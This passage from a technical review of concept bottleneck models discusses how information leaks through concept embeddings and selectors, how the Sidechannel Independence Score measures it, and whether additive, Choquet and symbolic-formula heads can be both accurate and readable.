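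The paper also argues that the leaky model uses its concepts much as the independent model does. For each species, it compared the five inputs with the largest weights in each head. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, close to the 4.5 for two independent models trained from different random starting points. Without the extra penalty, only 2.0 matched. This is evidence that the named concepts have similar weights in both models, but not that the predictions depend on them equally. Five hundred small weights can together affect a prediction more than five large ones, and most of the 26-point gain in accuracy has to come from information that the 22 concepts don't contain.

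This model also fits Debot and Marra's warning that a model can respond strongly to corrections and still rely heavily on a sidechannel. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, a model without leakage also explains its predictions only partially, and sees no argument for preferring that less accurate model. One argument for it is that people can still check rules about it, such as that nothing blue is an apple. If a linear head has 500 unnamed units next to the concepts, enough evidence from those units could outweigh "blue", even though people can read every weight.

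## Embedding-based heads and what passes through them

The 500 unnamed units in that model are separate from the concepts, so anyone can count them. An embedding-based head does not need separate units, because each concept reaches it as a vector that can also hold other information. Any such information is then labeled with the concept's name.

### Five steps from image to label

In the Concept Embedding Model (CEM) of 2022, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compute a label as follows:

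1. A neural network turns the image x into a list of numbers, h.
2. For each concept i, two small layers turn h into a "present" vector, ĉᵢ⁺ = a(Wᵢ⁺h + bᵢ⁺), and an "absent" vector, ĉᵢ⁻ = a(Wᵢ⁻h + bᵢ⁻). The function a is a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. For photographs, each vector has 16 entries.
3. A scoring function, with the same weights for every concept, takes both vectors and outputs p̂ᵢ, the probability that the concept is present.
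4. The model mixes the two vectors into one: ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢĉᵢ⁺ + (1 − p̂ᵢ)ĉᵢ⁻.
5. It joins the mixed vectors of all concepts end to end and applies a linear layer, which gives each label a score.

With 112 bird concepts, the linear layer takes 1,792 inputs and has 358,400 weights, 16 times as many as the 2020 linear bird head. Joint training fits all five steps at once.

To correct a concept, a user sets its probability to 1 or 0. If the model gives a spur a probability of 0.1 and the radiologist knows there is one, she sets the probability to 1, and the head receives ĉ⁺ instead of 0.1ĉ⁺ + 0.9ĉ⁻. She chooses which vector the head receives, but the network computes that vector from the x-ray.

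RandInt (short for random interventions) prepares the head for these switches during training. At each step, every concept has a 25% chance of having its predicted probability replaced with its true value. When this happens for a knee that has a spur, only the "present" vector reaches the head, so the label error adjusts that vector and not the "absent" one. CEMs trained without RandInt gained much less from corrections. RandInt had little effect on ordinary bottleneck models on the birds, and it hurt them on a task with too few concepts.

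### Accuracy and corrections since 2022

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared CEM with four other models, all with a single linear layer as the head. The table shows accuracy on four of their five tasks.

| Task | No concepts | Hard scores | Soft scores | Soft scores plus unnamed units | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 99.3% | 51.3% | 51.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Two arrows | 97.6% | 48.0% | 48.2% | 96.7% | 97.1% |
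| 200 birds, 112 concepts | 73.4% | 67.1% | 73.0% | 70.7% | 77.1% |
| 256 classes of face, 6 concepts | 26.8% | 24.2% | 25.1% | 30.2% | 30.6% |

The arrows give the clearest evidence of where the accuracy comes from. The two concepts record whether each arrow points within 90° of the same fixed direction, and the label is whether the arrows point within 90° of each other. For arrows with random directions, the label is true 75% of the time when the concept values match and 25% of the time when they differ. The best possible head that receives only the true concept values is therefore right 75% of the time. CEM was right 97% of the time, so the other 22 points must come from information about the arrows' directions that the concepts don't include.

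Later experiments showed the same pattern in photographs. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) compared CEM with two successors, IntCEM (from *Learning to Receive Help*) and their own MixCEM. They also randomly removed most of the concepts from two of the datasets.

| Accuracy before corrections | Birds, all concepts | Birds, a quarter of the concepts | Animals, all concepts | Animals, a tenth of the concepts |
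|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 71.2% | 71.4% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| One soft score per concept | 71.0% | 56.5% | 87.5% | 76.3% |
| CEM (2022) | 76.7% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% |
| IntCEM (2023) | 73.3% | 72.6% | 89.5% | 88.7% |
| MixCEM (2025) | 76.5% | 74.5% | 89.9% | 88.7% |

Removing three quarters of the bird concepts lowered the ordinary bottleneck model's accuracy by 14.5 points and CEM's by only 2.3. This is the reason to choose CEM for someone who wants accuracy from a short list of concepts. It also means that the remaining vectors give the head nearly all the information the missing concepts would have provided. Researchers are still working on incomplete lists, and *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also tests its method on datasets with concepts removed.

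CEM also responded well to concept corrections in the 2022 experiments. On the face dataset, where six concepts are far too few to determine the label, it gained much more from corrections than models with one score per concept. On the bird dataset, where the concepts nearly determine the species, most of the soft-score models gained more than CEM. The model with unnamed units hardly responded to corrections on either dataset.

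Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also deliberately entered wrong concept values. The accuracy of models with one score per concept fell quickly, while CEM tolerated a few mistakes. They see this as an advantage for users who make errors, and suggest that the "wrong" vector still carries information about the label. They are probably right, but that extra information is also a drawback. If someone tells the model that a crow has white wings and it still answers "crow", it is using something other than the stated wing colour to identify the bird.

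### Weights that change with the image

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues describe CEM's last layer as "an interpretable label predictor" because it is linear. To test this, take the score for one label, where wᵢ is the block of weights for concept i:

score = b + Σᵢ wᵢ·ĉᵢ.

Replace each ĉᵢ with its mixture, and collect the terms that contain p̂ᵢ:

score = [b + Σᵢ wᵢ·ĉᵢ⁻] + Σᵢ [wᵢ·(ĉᵢ⁺ − ĉᵢ⁻)] p̂ᵢ.

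This looks like an ordinary linear head, with an intercept in the first bracket and one weight per concept in the second. It is linear in the concept probabilities. But ĉᵢ⁺ and ĉᵢ⁻ come from the image, so the formula is really

score = B(x) + A₁(x)p̂₁ + A₂(x)p̂₂ + … + Aₖ(x)p̂ₖ,

with a new intercept and new weights for every image. The neural network in steps 1 and 2 chooses them, and nobody can read how.

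Suppose a model with two concepts and two-entry vectors calls a knee severe when its score is above zero. Its fixed weights are (1, 1) for the spur vector and (1, −1) for the narrowing vector, and b is −3. The network computes these vectors for two knees:

| Vector | Knee A | Adds to the score | Knee B | Adds to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spur present | (2, 1) | 3 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Spur absent | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 |
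| Narrowing present | (2, 0) | 2 | (2, 1) | 1 |
| Narrowing absent | (1, 1) | 0 | (1, 2) | −1 |

Putting these into the expansion gives each knee its own formula:

- Knee A: −2 + 2 × spur + 2 × narrowing
- Knee B: −4 + 1 × spur + 2 × narrowing

The model gives both knees the same probabilities, 0.9 for a spur and 0.6 for narrowing. (A scoring function can do this by computing 2.2 − 1.8 × the first entry of the "absent" vector and converting the result to a probability.) Knee A scores 1.0, which is severe, and knee B scores −1.9, which is mild. A radiologist then confirms that both knees have both findings. Knee A now scores 2 and knee B scores −1, so the labels still differ even though the two knees have the same, correct concept values.

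If she tried every combination, she would find that the model labels knee A severe only when it has both findings. It labels knee B mild whatever she enters, because that knee's highest possible score is −1.

An MLP head on single scores must give two knees the same label once every concept has been corrected and their scores match. Its rule is hard to read, but it is the same for every image. CEM's rule can change from image to image, even though its label layer is linear.

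From the expansion, the radiologist could see that each finding adds exactly 2 points for knee A and that the rest of the image subtracts exactly 2. But she can't learn why the image subtracts 2 from this knee and 4 from the other.

### What the entries mean

The bird model's 358,400 weights are fixed, so a reader can inspect them, but Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023) argue in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* that the individual numbers these weights multiply have no meaning. In their example, a vector that starts 2.3, 0.3, −3.5 stands for "yellow", but nothing tells a reader what the 0.3 measures. Eight of the paper's ten authors also worked on the original CEM. Their remedy keeps the vectors but uses them only to write a logic rule, which the model then applies to the plain concept scores.

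The objection holds even if someone studies every weight. A developer could scramble the 16 entries of each vector in any reversible way and adjust the weights to undo it. The predictions would stay the same but the individual weights would change, so their values can't have a meaning of their own.

Some of the 2022 paper's evidence that the vectors are meaningful also supports the critics. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that a bird's nearest neighbours by its "white wings" vector matched it on white wings and also tended to belong to the same species, so the vector contains clues to the species. They also trained a CEM on 28 of the bird concepts, and a simple linear model predicted the other 84 from its vectors with 94.3% accuracy. They took this as a sign of an interpretable representation, but for a radiologist it would mean that the vectors named "spur" and "narrowing" also describe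 findings that nobody listed.

Their measure of interpretability, the concept alignment score, can't detect this problem. It groups the images by their vectors for one concept and checks whether the images in each group have the same true value for that concept. A vector can pass this test and still contain any amount of other information. On the bird images, a network trained without any concepts scored 82.1, slightly higher than the bottleneck models with hard scores (81.2) and soft scores (80.8). CEM scored 86.1.

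CEM has a sidechannel because it computes its vectors from the whole image, but vectors do not have to carry extra information. Yin's SoftCBM, for example, computes each one from a single named quantity. A model can also use the same two vectors for every image, which makes A and B in the expansion constant and the head linear.

### Cutting off the sidechannel

Debot and Marra measure how much a model relies on such a path. They run the model twice on each input, once normally and once with the sidechannel replaced by a value that doesn't depend on the input, such as its average over the training data. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which both runs give the same label. A score of 100% means the sidechannel never decided the label.

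For the two knees, the average of the vectors gives the average of the two formulas:

−3 + 1.5 × spur + 2 × narrowing.

With the predicted probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, both knees score −0.45 and are labeled mild. Only knee B keeps its original label, so the SIS is 50%. Without the sidechannel, two knees with the same findings always get the same label.

The score is easy to explain to a user, which is one of its advantages over earlier measures based on information theory. It needs a reasonably large test set. Debot and Marra say that a measured score of 60% on 1,000 inputs means the true score is between 58% and 62% with 95% confidence, but the inequality they use gives about 56% to 64%.

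The score also needs a baseline. If a model labels 80% of faces "young", and without its sidechannel it labels every face "young", the SIS is 80% even though the concepts contribute nothing. The average vector can also make the score too low, because a nonlinear head may never have received a similar input in training. A label may then change more because the input is unusual than because information was lost.

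Debot and Marra tested five models on two tasks. On the CelebA dataset of celebrity photographs, the models judged from other facial attributes whether each person was male, young or attractive. Those attributes are the concepts, and they are not sufficient to determine the answer. In MNIST-Addition, the models added two handwritten digits. The concepts are the digits' identities, so they are sufficient, but no weighted sum of them gives the right answer. All the models rounded their concept scores to yes or no, which prevents leakage through intermediate values and leaves the sidechannel as the main path for extra information.

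Two of the models had MLP heads. One of these was a CEM whose head had several layers instead of the single linear layer used in 2022. A third model had a linear head that received the concepts and an unnamed vector, and the last two used logic rules.

When trained only for accuracy, the models had low scores on both tasks. Even the models with MLP heads scored low on the addition task, where the concepts contained everything the heads needed and the heads were flexible enough to use it. Ordinary training does not discourage use of the sidechannel, so the models used it.

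The researchers then added a penalty for any difference between the two runs, with a weight that sets how much accuracy to give up for independence. On the addition task, the models with MLP heads now reached high accuracy while hardly using the sidechannel. The linear model was either accurate but entirely dependent on the sidechannel, or independent of it but very inaccurate. The two rule-based models had the same difficulty, although one overcame it after Debot and Marra gave it better rules.

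If the vectors in the 2022 CEM are the same for every image, its linear layer is a plain linear head, which got none of the sums right in the earlier experiments of Debot and colleagues. The good result for CEM therefore depends on an MLP head that the 2022 model did not have.

### Opacity that moves

This result confirms Debot and Marra's argument, based on exclusive-or, that a simple head relies on its sidechannel for the concept combinations it can't compute. Replacing an MLP with a linear layer to make a model readable, while keeping a sidechannel to protect accuracy, may therefore make the model harder to understand. The linear layer's weights show how much each sidechannel unit counts, but not what it represents.

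Something like this happened with the faces. Debot and Marra inspected the linear head for the label "young" and found that many of its largest weights belonged to unnamed units. After training with the penalty, the largest weights belonged to concepts such as grey hair, and accuracy had fallen only from 84.94% to 84.75%. So the first model had relied on its unnamed units almost without need. (Weights are a rough guide here, since an unnamed unit can take larger values than a yes-or-no concept.)

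People can tabulate a small MLP over named concepts or check rules about it. They can't do this for a sidechannel, because the inputs that matter have no names that a rule could use. A readable head is useful when the label is close to a weighted sum of the concepts. On a task like digit addition, a model needs either an opaque head or an opaque sidechannel, unless its head is both readable and nonlinear.

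### Why good corrections don't settle it

CEM does use its concepts, as its strong response to corrections suggests. But correcting a concept and cutting off the sidechannel test different parts of the expansion. A correction changes p̂ᵢ but not the image, so the intercept B(x) and the weights Aᵢ(x) stay the same. Cutting off the sidechannel changes B and A while the probabilities stay fixed.

Knee A shows how a model can do well on the first test and badly on the second. Removing either finding changes its label from severe to mild, so the model appears to follow the radiologist closely. But replacing knee A's vectors with those of knee B, which has the same two findings, would lower its score from 2 to −1. Corrections can't reveal this because they never change the image.

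Accuracy after corrections has the same limitation. Espinosa Zarlenga reports that his bird model with 22 concepts and 500 unnamed units was more accurate after several corrections than a model without leakage was after all 22. He presents this as a success, and it is one for accuracy, but it also shows that the unnamed units were still contributing after the user had corrected the concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga also has a hypothesis about why CEM responds so well to corrections despite its leakage. Switching vectors doesn't erase the extra information, since both vectors carry it, and RandInt rewards the model for giving the right label when some concepts have their true values. He suggests that training then settles on the simplest solution, in which the head uses the switch to learn about the concept and the rest of the vector for everything else. On the 22 bird concepts, a CEM trained without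 RandInt hardly improved with corrections, but adding his penalty for wrong labels after full correction restored the response. The architecture and sidechannel were the same in both cases, so a model can learn to respond well to corrections without any restriction on the sidechannel.

Debot and Marra add that a model's response to corrections also depends on other factors, such as whether the corrected values resemble those from training. They tried two existing methods that encourage a model to use its concepts. One switches the sidechannel off in random training batches, and the other trains the concept part of the head to predict the label by itself. Both raised the SIS less than the direct penalty did. Models trained to depend less on the sidechannel, however, also gained more from corrections.

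### Corrections on unfamiliar images

The sidechannel can do practical harm when the input differs from the training data. Corrections should help most when, for example, an x-ray is grainy but still legible to a radiologist, since she can see the findings that the encoder misses. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) tested this situation on photographs by setting up to 10% of the values in each image to black or white.

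As the researchers corrected more concepts, an ordinary bottleneck model's accuracy on noisy photographs approached its accuracy on clean ones, and with all concepts corrected the two were equal. They must be equal at that point because the head receives only the corrected values. CEM remained much less accurate on noisy photographs even with every concept correct. Its vectors still came from the damaged image, and plots of them showed that the noisy and clean photographs formed separate clusters before and after correction. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

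One proposed minimum standard is that, after a user enters some true concept values, the model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that knows only those values. Otherwise the user would do better to ignore the image. None of the earlier models with a sidechannel met this standard reliably on noisy images.

Their own design, MixCEM, splits each vector into a part that is the same for every image and a residual that comes from the image. It multiplies the residual by 1 − H(p̂ᵢ) before adding the two, where H is the entropy of the concept's probability, a measure of doubt that runs from 0 to 1. About 92% of the residual gets through at a probability of 0.99, 53% at 0.9, and none at 0.5. Noisy images make the model less certain, so less of the residual reaches the head. If the residual is zero for every concept, the expansion has constant weights, and the head is an ordinary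 linear one that anyone can check.

Besides the usual two errors, MixCEM trains on the label error the head makes when it receives only the fixed vectors, mixed according to the true concepts. It drops residuals at random during training, and at inference it averages 50 predictions, each with different residuals dropped.

On the animal dataset with a tenth of the concepts, MixCEM with corrections was up to about 48% more accurate than CEM and 41% more accurate than IntCEM on noisy photographs. It met the minimum standard on most tasks. The main exception was CIFAR-10, probably because automatic labelling had made that dataset's concepts unreliable. Without corrections, noise still greatly reduced accuracy. On the bird dataset with a quarter of the concepts, 5% noise reduced MixCEM's accuracy from 74.5% to 29.7% and CEM's from 74.4% to 24.1%.

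An image can also be unfamiliar because of its background. In the TravelingBirds dataset, each species appears against a typical background during training, but the test photographs break that link. A sidechannel can carry the background to the head, and correcting the bird's features doesn't remove it. When the models had a quarter of the concepts and all of those were corrected, MixCEM was more than ten percentage points more accurate than IntCEM on the test photographs. With all the concepts and no corrections, the most accurate model used the same vectors for every image, which gave the background less opportunity to reach the head.

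MixCEM reduces the poisoning, but its sidechannel still isn't readable. On a clear image, most of the residual reaches the head, so two knees with the same findings can still get different grades. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also note that the method may fail when an image is so damaged that the expert can't recognise a concept and therefore can't correct it. The gate depends on the model's uncertainty, so if the encoder is confident but wrong about a spur in a bad image, the residual still reaches the head at almost full strength.

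## Nonlinear heads that can still be read

Most of the heads described so far are either linear, which limits the labels they can represent, or flexible but unreadable. Researchers have also built heads that allow nonlinear concept effects or interactions between concepts, but only in forms that a person can plot or write as a formula. If these heads match the accuracy of an MLP, developers don't have to choose between accuracy and readability.

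### One curve per concept

An additive head gives each concept its own curve and adds up the results:

score = b + f₁(ĉ₁) + f₂(ĉ₂) + … + fₖ(ĉₖ).

A linear head is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. *Neural Additive Models* (2020) proposed learning each curve with a separate neural network, and *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) plotted such curves for bird species. Each network has a single input, so a plot of its output shows everything it does, and nobody has to read its weights.

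The position of the pendulum in the earlier experiments, 8 sin θ + 10, is an additive function. Its curve for the pendulum's angle is a sine wave, and its curve for the light source is flat. On yes-or-no scores, however, an additive head can represent only what a linear head can, because each curve is evaluated only at 0 and 1, and a straight line through those two points gives the same values. It therefore fails on exclusive-or. With graded scores the curves can bend, but the effect of one concept still doesn't depend on another.

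An additive head can use leakage, but the leakage will be visible in its plot. In the example where one "bone spur" score falls into three bands, a single curve that rises at 0.7 and drops at 0.8 separates the classes perfectly, just as the MLP did. A radiologist who saw that bump could ask why a fairly confident spur prediction means class B and a very confident one means class A.

To capture interactions, the head can add functions of two concepts:

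score = b + Σ fᵢ(ĉᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(ĉᵢ, ĉⱼ).

A user can view each fᵢⱼ as a heat map with one concept on each axis. Ten concepts have 45 heat maps per label, and the 112 bird concepts have 6,216. *Neural Additive Models* warns that interactions may make a model harder to understand and suggests looking for a small number of crucial interactions.

The maps also create an ambiguity, because part of the spur curve could be moved into the map for spur and narrowing without changing any prediction. Someone who looked only at the curve would then misjudge the spur. The Hoeffding decomposition (1948) removes this ambiguity by requiring each map to average zero whenever either of its concepts is held fixed. For exclusive-or with four equally common cases, the decomposition is a constant of 0.5, two flat curves, and a map that adds 0.5 when exactly one side is narrow and subtracts 0.5 otherwise. The best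 linear head for this task also had zero weights, but the map shows how the concepts act together.

Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, get their curves from XGBoost, the boosted-tree method that classified the variable stars best. Their concept scores come from a vision-language model. The method has four steps:

1. For each class, train XGBoost on all the concept scores.
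2. Rewrite the trees' output as a sum of curves, using an algorithm that estimates the Hoeffding decomposition.
3. Keep only the concepts whose curves vary the most, up to a set number per class.
4. Train again on those concepts, and force each curve that mostly rises (or mostly falls) to do so everywhere.

The experiments leave out the two-concept maps to keep the number of concepts small. Bénard and colleagues suggest adding a new concept where an interaction matters, as with "both sides narrow" in the knee example. They compared their curves with linear heads that used the same number of concepts per class:

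| Task | Linear, 3 concepts | Curves, 3 concepts | Linear, 10 concepts | Curves, 10 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 27.5% | 55.4% | 62.1% | 66.9% |
| Overhead photographs, 45 kinds of scene | 67.3% | 81.6% | 88.3% | 87.5% |
| Land birds and water birds, 2 classes | 54.2% | 69.2% | 67.8% | 70.4% |
| 200 bird species | 29.4% | 31.8% | 64.5% | 62.6% |

The curves help most when there are few concepts. With ten concepts, the linear head matches or beats them on two of the four tasks. Bénard and colleagues explain that a linear head can approximate a curve by combining several correlated concepts, some of which have nothing to do with the class. On a dataset of everyday photographs, the linear head for "frog" used "horse's foot" and "feline" as positive evidence.

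To test this explanation, Bénard and colleagues added irrelevant concepts whose scores mixed the original scores with noise. On ImageNet, with five concepts per class, 72% of the concepts that the linear head selected were irrelevant, compared with 3.8% for the curves. On the 200 bird species, the figures were 72% and 24%. The curves therefore protect against concepts that merely repeat information from other concepts on the list, but not against scores that carry information about the label beyond what the listed concepts cover. The researchers say this kind of leakage can still occur.

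Most of the curves are nearly flat at low scores, rise or fall sharply at some threshold, and then flatten again. For the class "highway" in satellite images, "markings and lanes for traffic" raises the score and "natural and organic growth patterns" lowers it. In one photograph of a highway, the second concept subtracts 4.70 points, and in photographs of other scenes it can subtract about 9. Because the curves are added together, a computer can find the worst case for each one separately. For this photograph, these worst cases show that four concepts are enough to guarantee the label "highway" whatever values the others take.

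When a label depends on interactions between concepts, a separate curve for each concept can't capture them. *Neural Additive Models* left interactions to future work, and *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model* (2025) adds them. On photos of celebrities' faces, the 2025 paper's model with five concepts and their interactions outperformed a linear head with ten concepts.

### Weights on pairs of concepts

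A Choquet integral is a weighted average that also gives weight to groups of concepts. Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026), in *CHOQOLATE*, use a version limited to pairs. For concept scores between 0 and 1, it computes

score = Σ aᵢĉᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼ min(ĉᵢ, ĉⱼ) + Σ dᵢⱼ max(ĉᵢ, ĉⱼ).

The weights are zero or more and add up to 1. The minimum of two scores works like "and" because it is high only if both scores are high, while the maximum works like "or" because it is high if either score is.

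This head can represent the rule that a knee is damaged if either side has both a spur and a narrow joint space, which no linear head could do:

score = 0.5 × min(inner spur, inner narrowing) + 0.5 × min(outer spur, outer narrowing).

With yes-or-no concepts, every damaged knee scores at least 0.5 and every other knee scores 0. Exclusive-or is still impossible, because it requires the score to fall when the second side is also narrow. Since no weight is negative, raising a concept can never lower the score. This is an advantage for some uses, such as a single severity score, which is guaranteed not to fall when a finding gets worse.

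What the user sees is a word cloud, in which the size of each concept is its Shapley value, a standard measure of how much an input contributes. Here it equals the concept's own weight plus half the weight of every pair it belongs to. But it does not distinguish "and" from "or". Take two heads that both give 0.2 to spur, 0.2 to narrowing and 0.6 to the pair:

| Knee | Pair weight on the minimum | Pair weight on the maximum |
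|---|---|---|
| neither finding | 0 | 0 |
| spur only | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| both findings | 1 | 1 |

Both concepts have a Shapley value of 0.5 in both heads, so the two word clouds are identical, although the heads treat a knee with only a spur very differently. The user has to read the weights to tell the heads apart.

*CHOQOLATE* first combines the concepts into eight intermediate scores, called nodes, and then combines the nodes into a score for each class. With 226 bird concepts, each node has 51,076 weights, which is a lot to read. Training pushes most of them close to zero, and the concepts that keep larger weights often belong together. On photographs of cats, dogs and cars, one node combined "ear", "muzzle" and "torso", and another combined "bodywork", "license plate" and "engine".

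Kazmierczak and colleagues compared their model with four others that also had only eight intermediate units. It was the most accurate on architectural styles (68.9%, against 58.1% for the next best) and on types of location (64.2% against 56.9%), and it came second on the other two datasets. Its accuracy on the 200 bird species is unclear, because the main comparison gives 34.2% and a separate experiment gives 54.6%.

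On locations, adding the pair terms left accuracy essentially unchanged when the weights were already non-negative and added up to 1, so they don't explain the lead there. This is only one dataset, but it suggests that the restriction on the weights mattered more than the pair terms.

Readable weights also let people edit the model. Kazmierczak and colleagues tested this on a dataset where water birds usually appear against water, by setting the weights for the nine background concepts to zero. Without retraining, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 46.5% to 68.3%, though it varied a lot between runs.

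### A few formulas and a selector

De Santis and colleagues keep several formulas instead of one, and a neural network called the selector picks which to use for each input:

ŷ = fₘ(ĉ), where m = s(x).

The selector s looks at the input x and returns the number of a formula, and the chosen formula then computes the label from the concept scores. In the simplest version, every formula is linear. Two of them are enough for exclusive-or:

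- c₁ + c₂, for knees that are narrow on at most one side
- 2 − c₁ − c₂, for knees that are narrow on both sides

Both formulas are easy to read, but the interaction between the two concepts now happens in the selector.

With enough linear formulas, a mixture can approximate any continuous function of the concepts, but the number required can be enormous. De Santis and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error proportional to M^(−2/n), for M formulas and n concepts. Halving that bound requires 2^(n/2) times as many formulas, which is twice as many for two concepts, 32 times as many for ten, and about 7 × 10¹⁶ times as many for 112. In practice, small mixtures work only when the true relationship has a few simple cases.

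A CEM also applies a linear formula to each image, but it generates a new formula every time. De Santis and colleagues illustrate the difference with the weight of "brown underparts" towards the crested auklet, a seabird. This weight varied continuously around zero in a model that generates its weights for each image, but it had only two values in a mixture of two formulas, and a person can inspect both.

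### Turning an MLP into a formula

The formulas don't have to be linear. In the symbolic version of the model, the developer chooses which operations a formula may contain, and the training finds the formulas in three stages:

1. Train the concept encoder, the selector and several small MLPs together. The MLPs are placeholders for the formulas. The selector learns to divide the training data among them.
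2. For each MLP, search for a formula that reproduces its output on its share of the data. The search tool, PySR, keeps 40 populations of 60 candidate formulas and repeatedly varies them, favouring those that are both accurate and short. This is called symbolic regression.
3. Put the formulas in place of the MLPs, and adjust their numerical constants together with the encoder and the selector.

A developer can repeat the second stage with different operations without retraining the first. De Santis and colleagues did this for three imagined users. They measured each formula's complexity by counting its nodes, meaning its concepts, numbers and operations. The pendulum formula 8 × sin(θ) + 10 has six nodes: 8, ×, sin, θ, + and 10.

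| Head | Pendulum, average error | Pendulum, nodes | Word problems, average error | Word problems, nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLPs | 0.46 | 706 | 1.05 | 3,592 |
| Formulas with + and − | 3.80 | 3 | 2.73 | 4 |
| Formulas with +, − and × | 2.12 | 19 | 1.29 | 24 |
| Formulas that can also use sine, exponentials and others | 0.46 | 6 | 1.36 | 24 |

On the pendulum, the formula is as accurate as the MLP, and anyone who knows what a sine is can read it. The search returned 8.00006 sin(θ) + 9.99994, which is the true rule apart from rounding. If the user allows only addition, subtraction and multiplication, the search returns a longer formula with more than four times the error. A developer who rules out the right operation may therefore wrongly conclude that the task needs an opaque head.

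The MLPs do better on the word problems (the MAWPS dataset), but probably not because they found a better function. The problems follow four templates, such as N₀ × (N₁ + N₂), and the search recovered them in nearly every run. In the main comparison, a model that was given the four true formulas had an error of 1.00, while a model that found the same formulas by search had an error of 1.40. The second model's concept scores, which are the numbers its encoder extracted from the text, were off by 0.35 on average, compared with 0.25 for the first.

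On the arithmetic images, a single head of either kind was off by more than 8 because the concepts leave out the operator. A mixture of four symbolic formulas was off by only 2.85, close to the black box's 2.12, because its selector takes the image as input and can choose a formula based on the operator. The four formulas were the product, the quotient, the sum, and the first digit minus 0.83 times the second. A reader can see that the 0.83 should be 1, an error that would be hard to find in the weights of an MLP.

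### Accuracy, size and corrections

De Santis and colleagues compared all their models by accuracy and node count. A model is on the Pareto frontier if no other model is at least as good on both measures and better on one. MLP heads were rarely on it, because a linear or symbolic mixture usually matched their accuracy with far fewer nodes.

The bird tasks were an exception. The best readable mixture was five or six points less accurate than a mixture of five MLPs, at 70.9% versus 77.2% with only seven groups of concepts and 70.5% versus 75.5% with all 112 concepts.

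Correcting concepts helped most when the head matched the true rule. On the tasks with numerical labels, the error of the symbolic mixtures fell towards zero as De Santis and colleagues replaced more predicted concepts with true ones. The correct formula makes no error when it receives the exact angle, whereas an MLP that only approximates a sine still makes small ones. On the classification tasks, mixtures of linear formulas responded best to corrections among the models that people can inspect as a whole.

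They also replaced half of each input with random noise. The symbolic mixtures recovered once the concepts were corrected. A model that generates a new linear formula for each input began with an error of about 100 and recovered poorly even when given every true concept. In this model, as in CEM, the damaged input affects the weights.

### Counting nodes

Node count is a limited measure of readability. The linear head for all 112 bird concepts has 67,458 nodes, about three per weight, and the single MLP head has 7.6 million. A birder can still read the linear head in parts, which the count does not capture.

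Node counts can also rank short formulas in the wrong order. *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* (2023) points out that f(g(h(x))) has four nodes and f(x) + h(x) × g(x) has eight, although the longer formula is simpler. A reader can examine its three functions separately but has to work through the nested ones in order. *Complexity Measures for Multi-objective Symbolic Regression* (2021) likewise concludes that length is only partly related to simplicity.

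*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) surveyed 334 people about how well they understood various formulas, and used their answers to build a measure that also accounts for operations such as sines and how they are nested. De Santis and colleagues report other measures, including depth and a count that gives sines and exponentials double weight. They assume that the user understands each symbol, so they let the user choose the operations.

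The frontier can mislead because it also includes models that are small but useless. On the 112 bird concepts, one model with logic rules was on the frontier under all six complexity measures. It had 1,855 nodes and identified 0.6% of the birds correctly, compared with 0.5% for guessing.

The rules in that model failed because each was a conjunction, which holds only if every concept in it has the right value. The encoder gets about 95% of the bird concepts right. If its mistakes were independent, a rule with all 112 concepts would hold for only about 0.4% of the birds it was meant for. The same kind of model was no better than chance on CIFAR-10, which also has more than 100 concepts, but it reached 96.5% accuracy on the animals, which have nine. The heads with linear formulas kept working as the number of concepts grew, because one wrong concept shifts the total by only one weight.

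The counts also leave out the selector, the neural network that selects which formula applies. The 24 nodes for the word problems cover only the four formulas.

### What the selector decides

De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that their selector is a black box, so users can't see why it chose a particular formula. Debot and colleagues prove how serious this can be for their own model, in which a selector picks one of several logic rules. Suppose the model has learned three rules:

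- always answer yes
- answer yes only if every concept is present
- answer yes only if every concept is absent

The selector can answer yes by picking the rule "always yes". It can answer no by picking "every concept present" if at least one concept is absent, and "every concept absent" otherwise. It can therefore give either answer for any input, whatever the concepts are. The rules are still readable, but they don't explain the prediction, because the selector has become what Debot and colleagues call "a proxy for y". In a mixture of linear formulas, the selector can do the same with two constant formulas, ŷ = 0 and ŷ = 1.

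A person who looked through this rulebook would notice "always yes", and a check that blue objects are never apples would fail. Less extreme cases are harder to notice. Suppose the two rules for "apple" are "red and round" and "green and round". Both are sensible, but they disagree on a round green object, so the selector decides the label when it picks a rule. The rules determine the label only for inputs where they all agree.

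Debot and colleagues discourage useless rules by adding a training term that rewards a rule for resembling the concepts of the examples it accepts. This makes the rules more meaningful, but the selector can still supply information that the concepts lack. When they removed the concepts for the digits 0 and 1 from the addition task, a model with an MLP head got 72.5% of the sums right and theirs got 94.7%. They present this as an advantage, which it is for accuracy. On the animal task with nine concepts, adding a second linear formula raised accuracy from 74.2% to 97.3%. A single MLP head had added almost nothing on this task, so nearly all of that gain must have come from information the selector extracted from the photographs.

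The selector is therefore a narrow sidechannel. A choice among four formulas carries at most two bits, whereas CEM passes on 16 numbers for every concept. The selector is also easier to examine, since a user can run all four formulas on an input and see whether the choice affects the label. Debot and Marra's sidechannel score measures how often the choice has an effect.

A developer could close this path by giving the selector only the concept scores. The exclusive-or mixture would still work, because the scores show whether both sides are narrow. With few yes-or-no concepts, someone could also tabulate which formula the selector picks for each combination of concepts. The arithmetic mixture would stop working unless the developer added the operator to its list of concepts.

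## Whether people gain from seeing how concepts combine

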